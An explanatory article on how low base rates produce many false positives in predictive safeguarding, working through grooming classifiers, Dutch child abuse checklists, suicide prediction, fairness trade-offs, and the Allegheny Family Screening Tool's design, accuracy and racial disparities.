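# Base rates and false positives in predictive safeguarding: child welfare algorithms, online grooming detection and AI chatbots

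## How rare harms turn accurate tests into false alarms

Predictive safeguarding uses statistical models to identify children at risk of abuse or neglect, or adults who may harm them, before anyone has proved harm. Child protection agencies may use predictive risk models, which estimate from past records how likely a future event is, such as a child's removal from home. Other models scan messages for signs of grooming, in which an adult builds contact with a child in order to abuse the child sexually. Schools run software over pupils' accounts, and AI chatbot companies run automated checks on what people type. All of these systems can flag a person or a message, and someone then has to decide how to respond.

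The harms are rare among the people and messages the systems check, so even a fairly accurate model can flag many more innocent people than guilty ones. People disagree about how often the harm occurs in the group being checked and how much weight each kind of error deserves, but nobody seriously disputes the arithmetic.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a messaging service runs a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) over 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 involve grooming. The classifier flags 90% of the grooming conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented and favorable to the classifier.

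| | Grooming | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of conversations that involve the harm, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 90 of 100. The ten it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 10,089, or 0.9%. The system raises about 111 false alarms for every real case it flags.

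Sensitivity and the false positive rate each come from a single column of the table. Precision comes from the top row, which mixes the two columns, so it depends on how many harmless conversations were screened. People easily confuse these measures, even in print. *Diagnostic Tools in the Detection of Physical Child Abuse*, a 2022 review, gives a "false-positive rate of 0.97" for a checklist in Dutch emergency rooms, but 0.97 is the share of flagged children who had suffered no abuse. Going by the review's other numbers (4,290 children, a base rate of 0.07%, no missed cases), the false positive rate, which is the share of children without abuse who were flagged, was only about 2%.

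Bayes' rule gives precision for any base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the share of everything checked that is correctly flagged, and the bottom is the share that is flagged at all. The rule is easier to use in odds. Before the check, the odds that a given conversation involves grooming are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, known as the positive likelihood ratio. Here it is 90, so the odds after a flag are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. A flag is strong evidence, but the odds remain low because grooming is so rare to begin with.

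A study by Eddy showed that physicians often cannot correctly combine a disease's base rate with a test's error rates. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, an article on medical decision making, adapts an example from that study. In it, one woman in 100 at a routine screening has breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women get a false positive. A woman with a positive mammogram has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer.

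### Choosing whom to score

Suppose the same classifier is applied only to 1,000 conversations that a parent, a teacher or a moderator has already referred, of which 100 are real cases. It flags 90 of the real cases and 9 of the 900 harmless conversations, so its precision is 91%. The choice of whom to score can therefore matter as much as the design of the model. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores only families whom someone has reported to a hotline, whereas the message scanning debated in the European Union would cover everyone who uses a service.

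The 91% is probably too high, because the error rates are unlikely to stay the same among referred cases. Something in those 900 harmless conversations worried the people who referred them, and it may well mislead the classifier too. If the false positive rate among referred cases were 10% instead of 1%, the classifier would raise 90 false alarms alongside its 90 correct flags, and precision would be 50%. That is still more than fifty times the precision of scanning everybody, but a system confined to referrals can never find a child whom nobody has referred.

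Research on suicide prediction shows how much precision depends on the base rate. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found positive likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10, far below the 90 in the invented example. With those ratios, precision would be 0.06% to 0.10% for predicting suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is also 0.01%. It would be 11% to 17% for suicide after a hospital stay for self-harm (base rate 2%), and 53% to 66% for repeated self-harm after such a stay (base rate 16%).

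A shorter prediction window also raises the number of false alarms for each correct prediction, because fewer harms occur in a day than in a year. In *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 article, a model of patients recently discharged from psychiatric care has about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over one year and 4,600 or more over a single day. These figures are calculated from published rates, not counted from patients, but they are relevant to any system whose users want to know whether something will happen tonight.

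Dutch doctors have in effect tested a child abuse check on an unselected population. Every general practitioner at five out-of-hours clinics around Utrecht had to fill in a five-question checklist for every child. Schouten, van Stel and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Checklist for Child Abuse in Out-of-Hours Primary Care*, followed a year of its use on 50,671 children. The checklist flagged 108 of them. Within ten months somebody had reported 9 of the 108 to child protection services, so precision was 8.3%. The researchers also followed up 5,484 children without a flag and found reports on 52, which scales up to about 478 missed children over the year. The checklist found 9 of 487, or 1.8%. (The paper's main table gives a sensitivity of 14.8%, but that table sets all the flagged children beside roughly a ninth of the others, which makes the checklist look better at finding cases than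 it was.)

The false positive rate in Utrecht was only about 0.2%, but wrong flags outnumbered right ones eleven to one because the base rate was about 1% and the checklist missed nearly all the reported children. Some of the 99 wrong flags may still have identified families in trouble, since a report to child protection is only a proxy for harm. Dutch doctors have a right to report but no duty to, and clinic staff may have arranged help for some flagged children instead of reporting them. Precision also depends partly on what a flag is taken to mean. In the earlier emergency-room study, it was 3% for inflicted injury but, as Schouten and colleagues note, 33% for any concern that called for social services.

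### Checking twice

One remedy is to check the flagged conversations again. Suppose the 10,089 flags from the million conversations go to a second check with the same error rates, 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The second check keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, which raises precision from 0.9% to about 45%. But it also drops nine real cases, so the system now misses 19 of the 100.

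This works only if the two checks make independent errors, meaning that a harmless conversation the first check wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, their errors are unlikely to be independent. If an affectionate exchange between an uncle and his niece looks like grooming to one model, it may also mislead other models trained on similar data. A human reviewer who reads the same excerpt, and knows that the system flagged it, may make the same mistake. If the second check wrongly keeps half of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 5,000 remain beside the 81 real cases, and precision is 1.6%. Running the same model on the same text twice doesn't help. A second check is useful when it draws on new information, such as what the child says when a trusted adult asks.

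### What "accuracy" and AUC hide

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. The invented classifier is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate and find no children. The real checklist in Utrecht was also less accurate than a program that flagged nobody. It was wrong about 577 children (99 false alarms and about 478 misses), for an accuracy of 98.9%, while a program that flagged nobody would have been wrong about 487, for an accuracy of 99.0%.

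The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, brought this comparison to the tests that clinical psychologists used for diagnosis and prognosis. They held that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than one could reach from the base rates alone. Readers could not judge most published tests this way because, Meehl and Rosen complained, base rates were "virtually never reported". According to a 1993 article, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the two had also noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy, which amounts to ignoring the base rate.

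Their criterion is too strict for safeguarding, since it counts a missed child and a false alarm as equally bad. But the underlying argument was soon applied to predicting child abuse. In *Child Abuse Screening*, Daniel (1977) worked out what a national screening programme in the United States would produce at several assumed base rates. She expected low practical usefulness and an "unacceptably large social cost" at every one. She also questioned whether abuse and accident are cleanly separate categories, as the calculations assume. If they aren't, some cases counted as errors have no correct classification.

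MacMillan (2000), writing with the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, advised against screening to identify people at risk of suffering or committing maltreatment, because false positive rates were high and people could be labelled as potential child abusers. One interview in the evidence had a precision of 6.6% for physical abuse and a sensitivity of 55.6%, so it was wrong about most of the parents it flagged and missed nearly half of the real cases. Some screening studies still lack base rates, and *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment*, a 2020 review, could report false positives and false negatives only for those whose samples allowed an estimate of prevalence.

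AUC is a more respected measure than accuracy, but it also hides the problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on how many harmless cases there are. The invented classifier has the same AUC on a million conversations as on a thousand referrals, as long as its error rates carry over. *Potential Child Abuse Screening in Emergency Department* reports a test of a six-question screen on 6,120 young children. The screen had an AUC of 99.2% and flagged all 35 children whom a specialist team judged to be victims. It also flagged 102 others, so about three in four flags were wrong.

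Rarity also makes these measures hard to estimate. With only nine correct flags, the precision in Utrecht could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.9% to 15.2%. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, an article on suicide prevention, notes that when an outcome is rare, studies may need prohibitively large samples, and the people a tool ranks as most at risk may still face a low absolute risk.

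### Setting the threshold

Most models give each case a score, and the system flags cases that score above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The table below shows one model from *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* at five thresholds. The model predicted suicidal behaviour among 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed it, and had an AUC of 0.77. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many more false alarms there are for each additional patient found by moving down one row.

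| False positive rate | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra patient found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 51 | 75 | 1% | 75 |
| 5% | 12 | 40 | 375 | 3% | 27 |
| 10% | 19 | 33 | 751 | 2% | 54 |
| 20% | 33 | 19 | 1,502 | 2% | 54 |
| 52% | 47 | 5 | 3,914 | 1% | 172 |

No threshold gives a precision above 3%, but the choice of threshold changes how many extra false alarms come with each additional patient found. Someone who moves from the 5% row to the 10% row accepts 54 more false alarms for each additional patient found, and is acting as if a missed patient were at least 54 times as bad as a false alarm.

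Conversely, one can derive the threshold from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is r times as bad, and a case has probability q of being real. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − q from flagging the case and rq from leaving it alone, so flagging is better when q is greater than 1/(1 + r). The threshold is about 6% if r is 15 and 1% if r is 99.

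Estimates of r are scarce. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, cites figures from 2.6 to more than 15. On the multiple sclerosis data, flagging nobody would be better even if r were 15, since the best row has about 31 false alarms for each patient found. But r depends on what a flag leads to, and a friendly phone call does much less damage to a wrongly flagged family than an investigation does. The Canadian task force that rejected screening strongly recommended home visits by nurses to first-time mothers who were teenagers, single or poor. Most of those mothers would never have harmed a child, so for them a false alarm meant a visit from a nurse. In one trial, the visited mothers had about half as many reports of child abuse and neglect over 15 years as the control group (0.29 against 0.54).

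### Unequal base rates and fairness

Recorded base rates often differ between groups of people, and then a model that is equally precise for every group will generally make unequal errors. Bayes' rule, rearranged, shows why:

false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

In a hypothetical example, a model screens two groups of 1,000 families. The base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 50% in both. In group A it finds 120 of the 200 real cases and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 harmless families, a false positive rate of 15%. In group B it finds 60 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 harmless families, a rate of 6.7%. A harmless family is therefore 2.25 times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though half of the flagged families in each group are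 real cases. As long as precision and sensitivity are equal across the groups, this ratio depends only on the two base rates, so a better model would not remove it, though greater precision would lower both false positive rates.

Chouldechova used this formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to assess defendants. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score answered that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims could be true because the base rates differed. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended according to official records. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool that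 is equally precise for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 20% of the people who score 20% are real cases, whichever group they belong to. Real cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should harmless cases. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and it can come close to meeting them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so returning the decision to human caseworkers would not avoid the conflict.

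Neither result settles which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. In the invented example, lowering group A's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping precision at 50% would mean finding only about 53 of its 200 real cases instead of 120, so the model would miss more abused children in the group where abuse is more common. Alternatively, both groups could have a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. Precision would then be 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so a caseworker who knows this has a reason to treat identical flags differently depending on the child's group. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be preferable, at least in some cases, because where a flag brings a penalty, unequal false positive rates lead directly to disparate impact, a heavier burden on one group from a tool that does not single that group out.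 Where a flag brings help that people want, the group with more flags arguably benefits.

The results also depend on the recorded outcomes being accurate. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the figures she had, so some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend, and the size of that error may differ by race. Child protection records have the same weakness. MacMillan describes a trial that randomly assigned 314 high-risk pregnant women to comprehensive health services or standard care. Three years later, 10.6% of the children in the comprehensive services group had neglect reports, compared with 4.1% in the standard care group. The researchers concluded that the extra services had not caused more neglect. The mothers who received them had made about twice as many paediatric visits, and more professionals had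 been in a position to notice and report neglect.

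## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: what it predicts and how often it is right

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The county, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, was the first place to use an automated predictive risk model for this purpose. The tool's lead designer had already built a similar model in New Zealand, where a minister stopped the study meant to test it.

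### The New Zealand model

The economist Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues built the earlier model for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. It covered children whose families had received a welfare benefit before the child turned two. The model used 132 variables from existing government records to predict whether officials would substantiate abuse or neglect (find that it had happened) by the child's fifth birthday. Its AUC was 76%.

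Officials had substantiated maltreatment for 47.8% of the children in the top-scoring tenth, so a flag on a child in that tenth would have been wrong slightly more often than right. That precision is still high for a rare outcome. Only 5.4% of all New Zealand children have a maltreatment finding by age five, according to the University of Auckland's *Vulnerable Children*, the project's report. No threshold could have caught every child with a finding, because the model scored only 83% of them, according to the Ministry of Social Development's summary of the same research, also titled *Vulnerable Children*.

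In a 2014 briefing paper for the new minister, Anne Tolley, the ministry proposed a two-year observational study of whether the children rated as high risk did come to harm (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022, *Governing by the Algorithm*). Officials meant to score all 60,000 children born in a year (RNZ, 2015, *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'*).

In AUT's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (2015), Vaithianathan compared using such a model to walking through a maternity ward and identifying the one child in five who has ten times the other children's chance of being maltreated. If she is right, and 5.4% of the 60,000 newborns would have a finding by age five, the risk is about 19% in the flagged fifth and 2% among the rest. The model would flag 12,000 newborns, of whom about 2,300 would later have a finding and 9,700 would not, which is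 about four wrong flags for each right one. It would also miss about 900 children who would later have a finding.

Tolley refused, writing "These are children not lab rats," according to VINE's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*. Press reports had described a study that would rate newborns and then leave the high-risk ones alone to see whether the predictions came true, though Bukowitz and O'Loughlin say that Tolley misunderstood the ministry's intentions. ANZSOG, a school of government, recounts that she also saw the model as a top-down device that let officials avoid working with communities. The statistician Nevil Pierse, one of the two academics whom the ministry had commissioned to give differing views, also objected, writing that the whole study should stop, as McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

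The dispute exposed a problem that every later model shares. The most reliable way to find out whether a high-risk child will come to harm is to do nothing and watch, which no decent agency can do. Developers therefore have to work from records of children whose lives the agency has already affected.

The ministry meanwhile tested a more limited use of the model, on children who had already been reported. Allegheny County chose to use its tool at the same stage.

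### From the hotline call to the score

The county's Department of Human Services asked for proposals in 2014 and picked Vaithianathan's team from 15 bids. In mid-2015 the team and the county decided to use a model only after a report had come in, which they considered the most promising and ethical option. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists a total cost of $1,185,424, about a third of it for two outside evaluations.

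The process starts when someone, such as a teacher or neighbour, reports a concern to the state or county hotline. If the report alleges abuse or severe neglect, Pennsylvania law requires an investigation to begin within 24 hours, whatever the tool's score. Such reports made up about 18% of the total after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The rest concern matters such as truancy, a parent's drug use or less severe neglect. For these, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate the report (screen it in) or not (screen it out). This is the only decision the tool is meant to inform.

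The screener takes down the allegation, identifies everyone in the household and runs the tool. It pulls records from the county's data warehouse on the children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults at the address. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) lists the sources for version 1, which included past child protection reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, mental health and addiction treatment, and the poverty rate of the family's ZIP code. The developers built more than 800 variables from these records and gave 112 of them a weight.

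For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. That probability is converted into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of past records. The score is a ranking rather than a probability, so a 20 means the child is among the 5% of reported children with the highest estimated risk. The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the household. In April 2017 about 10% of reports got no score because the county had no information about the family beyond details such as age and address.

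Version 1 of the model left out the allegation because the model was meant to add to the screener's judgment. The score summarized the family's history, and the screener was to weigh it against what the caller had said.

A high score makes investigation the default. Version 1 labelled the highest-scoring group "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could overrule this and often did. Neither the investigator who visits the family nor the court ever sees the score.

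### What has changed since 2016

Version 1 also contained a model that predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again within two years. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. The developers dropped this re-referral model in version 2, which replaced version 1 in December 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same issue. New reports were also the stage of the process with the greatest racial imbalance.

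The developers also removed welfare records and most of the mental health records because the county now recorded them differently, and the old weights no longer fitted. They added birth records and, at the screeners' request, the current allegation. They switched from ordinary logistic regression to LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak predictors.

Version 2 came with a "high-risk protocol". If a child scored above 17 and the household included a child of 16 or younger, the software defaulted to screening the report in, and a supervisor had to justify any departure in writing. This protocol covered 24% of reports. A "low-risk protocol" recommended screening out when no child scored above 10 and all were at least 12. It covered 4% of reports.

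Version 3 followed in July 2019. That October, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), the county widened the low-risk rule to scores of 12 or less in households with no child aged 6 or under. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. Both rules still stood in April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described them. In 2026 the county presents the tool on its website as in use.

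### Precision and missed cases

About 9% of the children reported between March 2010 and April 2014 went into foster care within two years. The rate was 13% for those the county investigated and 5% for those it screened out. The table applies the published rates for version 1 to 1,000 reported children, counting a child again for each new report. The rows add up to slightly less than 1,000 because the published shares are rounded.

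| Band in version 1 | Children | Removed within two years | Not removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 4 | 196 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 280 | 12 | 268 | 4.4% |
| High | 270 | 24 | 246 | 8.9% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 240 | 54 | 186 | 22.3% |

The top band has a precision of 22%, meaning that between three and four of its children stayed at home for each one who went into care. It includes 54 of the 94 children who were removed, a sensitivity of 57%, and its false positive rate is about 21%. If the county had also investigated the "high" band by default, it would have found 24 more of the removed children and investigated 246 more who stayed at home, about ten for each additional child found.

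Version 2 looks much better. Its high-risk flag has a precision of 47.6% and a sensitivity of 53.7%, though the accompanying text gives 43% and 55%. At the first pair of rates, 1,000 investigated reports would produce about 113 correct flags, 125 false ones and 98 missed cases. Only about 55% of children with the top score of 20 went into care.

Most of the apparent gain comes from the way the developers counted. For version 1, they counted individual children, investigated or not. For version 2, they counted only investigated reports, and treated a flag as right if any child in the report went into care. This change raised the base rate from about 9% to about 21%. The positive likelihood ratio, which allows a fairer comparison, is about 2.8 for version 1 and 3.4 for version 2, so the flag became somewhat more informative, but far from twice as informative.

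The county says in its FAQ that the new model "is better than digital mammography in asymptomatic women". A flag is right more often than the positive mammogram in the earlier example, where 7.8% of women with a positive result had cancer, but that is because removal is about twenty times as common among investigated families as cancer was among the women screened. The mammogram is stronger evidence than a flag, with a likelihood ratio of about 8.

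The tool's reported AUCs also call for caution. The developers first reported 76% to 77% for version 1, which the county later corrected to 70%. The developers had tested the model on records set aside from training, but some of the children in those records had siblings in the training data. Siblings share much of their recorded history, so the test was partly on families already used in training. Before this came to light, the team had reported an AUC of 88% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. When they rebuilt the tool and kept children from the same report together, a random forest reached 76%, about the same as the LASSO model. The data had also changed, but the leak between siblings probably explains much of the random forest's drop.

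A screening tool with modest accuracy can still do better than the alternatives. A simple rule that flags any report involving someone with at least two other reports in the past year picked out 21% of reports, and 15% of those led to foster care. When the developers took the same number of reports from the top of the model's ranking, 27% led to foster care. Human screeners, working without a score, had investigated nearly half of the reports open to their discretion, and 13% of the investigated children went into care. That last figure may overstate the screeners' accuracy, since an investigation can itself lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened.

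How the county used the better ranking is harder to measure. The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University as evaluators, and they compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool with about 20,000 reported in the 17 months from October 2019. Staff became less likely to investigate low-scoring children and more likely to investigate high-scoring ones, while the overall investigation rate rose by two percentage points. The share of investigations that ended with the county opening a case for services fell by 20%, though one might expect it to rise if screeners were choosing better. It also fell by 18% among the reports that the law requires the county to investigate, where the score plays no part, so the tool probably had little to do with the drop.

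### Foster care as a stand-in for harm

All of these figures use removal from home as the outcome, but the county wants to know which children are in danger. Its own descriptions of the tool are inconsistent. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", while another county page of the same name says that it predicts future involvement in child welfare. The model learned to predict court-ordered removal, a proxy for harm.

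The developers chose to predict removal because it is common enough to model and happens when someone has judged a home to be seriously unsafe. Pennsylvania has no very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment for the reports on which screeners have discretion. Deaths and near-deaths are clear-cut but too rare to train on. Only 21 children had been reported more than 50 days before they died or suffered a critical injury from maltreatment, and staff had screened out 10 of them.

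The agency itself helps decide whether a child is removed, which is the outcome the model predicts. If caseworkers are quicker to seek the removal of children from poor families, or from families they already know, a model trained on removals will give those families higher scores, and its predictions will come true. A high AUC doesn't rule out this bias, because it measures how well the model predicts the agency's decisions, including the mistaken ones. The count of missed cases also leaves out abuse that nobody notices. A child who suffers such abuse enters the data as unharmed, and the model learns to score similar children as lower risk.

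The county replies that a judge decides on removal, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. This only partly meets the objection, because a judge can refuse to remove a child but sees only the families whom the agency has investigated and brought to court. Vaithianathan and colleagues are more candid than the county, calling it a valid concern that such models "may be predicting the risk of institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying danger.

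The developers trained and tested the removal model only on reports that the county had investigated, but screeners use it on every report, including the kinds that earlier screeners dismissed. Nobody knows how often removal would have followed if the county had investigated those. The records also cover some families far better than others. Publicly funded treatment for depression or addiction appears in the data, but private treatment does not.

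Once the tool is in use, its scores can also affect the data used to build the next version. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation makes removal more likely, and a removal then counts as evidence that the score was right. Hiding the score from investigators reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, because the score has already influenced which families they visit.

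The county has noticed that high scores often reflect factors other than the danger in the report. Many of the children who triggered the high-risk rule were older, and their long history with child protection had raised their scores. Screeners did not consider the allegations to be abuse or neglect. The county considered steering such young people to other kinds of help instead of investigating their families.

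### The test against hospital injuries

The developers used hospital records, which the agency does not control, to test whether the score tracks harm as well as agency decisions. They worked with doctors at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children. A third party matched the hospital's records to those of 64,371 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016. About a quarter of these children had visited the emergency department or been inpatients between 2002 and 2015. The researchers compared each child's highest removal score from any report with the hospital's injury codes.

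| Hospital event | Children whose highest score was 1 | Children whose highest score was 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | about 21 |
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | about 17 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

This is evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. Caseworkers do not assign hospital codes, and recorded rates of assault and self-harm rise steeply with the score, while the rate of falls, which happen to children in all kinds of families, changes only slightly. Even so, only about 3 in 100 children with the top score had a recorded assault.

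The design also exaggerates the link between scores and injuries. It counts injuries from before the report as well as after it, so an assault could have prompted the report that produced the high score. Children with many reports had more chances to reach a high maximum score.

For version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the analysis in four ways, some of which counted only injuries after the scored report. They also added a placebo, childhood cancer, which a good score should not predict because maltreatment does not cause it. The table gives the odds ratios for hospital visits after a report, comparing children with and without a high-risk flag. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and only the 95% confidence interval for cancer among all children (0.95 to 1.61) includes 1.

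| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 1.68 |

The flagged children did have more injuries later, but the differences are far smaller than one would expect from the ratios of 17 and 21. Those ratios compare the two extremes of the scale, while the differences here are between about a quarter of reports and all the others. If 1% of unflagged children later had an abusive injury, an odds ratio of 1.46 would mean that about 1.5% of flagged children did.

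The authors' own table does not support the "only" in their conclusion, drawn from the cancer result, that the tool identifies "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only". The link with abusive injury is weaker than the link with injuries in general. Among non-Black children the placebo test failed, since a flag predicted cancer about as well as it predicted abusive injury. This may be because the score partly tracks poverty, poor health or how often a family uses this hospital. The hospital data show that high-scoring children are worse off than low-scoring ones, but not that the score separates maltreatment from other kinds of trouble, which matters when the response is an investigation for maltreatment.

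Deaths and near-deaths show the same pattern. The mandatory band in version 1 included 49% of the children with a recorded death or near-death, and about a quarter of all reports. But the county had set the threshold partly to capture these children, and many of the deaths and near-deaths happened before or at the same time as the report. They are also so rare, at around 0.1% of records, that only about one flag in 500 would concern a child with a recorded death or near-death.

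### Scoring families whom nobody has reported

Much of the Allegheny tool's precision comes from scoring children only after someone has reported a concern to the hotline. This is why the base rate is about 9%. If the county ran version 1 on all its children, with the same threshold and error rates, and 1% of them went into care within two years, precision would fall from 22% to under 3%. The true figure would probably be higher, because most families have few records and would score low, but precision would certainly fall. Scoring every child could, however, identify some children before anyone has reported them.

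The county has since tried this with newborns through its Hello Baby programme, which began in 2020. The programme uses linked records to score families around the time of a birth and offers the most intensive support, such as home visits, to those with the highest scores. The help is voluntary, and parents can opt out of the scoring. For most wrongly flagged families, the result is therefore an offer they can decline. The proxy problem remains, since this model also predicts removal from home. Families that fear the child protection agency may also refuse help from the same department, and some of them may be among the most in need.

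Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, planned something closer to the New Zealand study. It wanted to combine records on all families with children and give points for warning signs such as a parent's mental illness, unemployment or missed medical and dental appointments, so that social workers could step in early. None of these signs is rare, and most parents who show them never mistreat a child. The plan became public in 2018 and drew heavy criticism as surveillance of ordinary families. Gladsaxe never obtained the legal exemption it needed to combine the data, and the scheme did not go into operation. It would have scored parents even if no one had reported them, and they could not have opted out. A high score would have brought them to the attention of social workers who can start a child protection case.

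## Race, disability and human judgment in Allegheny and Colorado

About half of the reports that Allegheny County's call screeners have discretion over involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 25% more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving white children. A model trained on records from such a system could preserve that gap, or narrow it by giving staff the same kind of summary of every family's history. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities, and they often disagree because they compare the tool with different baselines.

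### Poverty, jail and disability in the score

Virginia Eubanks, an academic who wrote about the tool in *Automating Inequality*, argues that the county's records over-represent poor families because those families rely more on public services. A 2018 letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette quotes her as saying that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". According to the letter, a family reported because of its poverty will often still be poor a year later, when someone may report it again. If staff had dismissed the first report, the second would have counted as a correct prediction for version 1's re-referral model, which has since been abandoned.

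The county replied that Eubanks's account "has numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) responded by asking the county to publish more about the tool's errors, because a *New York Times Magazine* article had called the tool 90% accurate. If that figure was the share of correct decisions, it was little evidence that the tool worked, since a program that never flagged anyone would have been about as accurate.

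The county's broader defence is that human judgment was worse. According to its web page on the tool, staff working without a score had dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. But "highest-risk" seems to refer to the model's own ranking, and if so, these figures show only that staff and the model disagreed. The county also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who judged the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives.

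*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group, analysed the scores using the county's data on reports from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of the model in use in July 2021, a revision of version 2. It first examined the software's practice of judging a household by its highest-scoring child. If someone reports a concern about a five-year-old who scores 5, and her siblings score 10 and 18, the software labels the household high risk, although the child in the report scores in the bottom quarter.

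Using the highest score also produces more flags. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39% chance of including at least one child in that range. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller, but large households still have more chances to reach the threshold.

When the ACLU analyzed children individually, scores had a similar distribution in Black and non-Black families, except at 1 and 20. With one result per household, 33% of Black households would have been labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. Household size alone does not explain the difference, since Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

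Part of the difference comes from what the ACLU calls "ever-in" variables, which record whether anyone on the report has ever appeared in a particular public database.

| Record for at least one person on the report | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

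These records never expire. A parent who once spent time in the county jail keeps that record, whatever the charge and even without a conviction, so the family cannot lower this part of its score.

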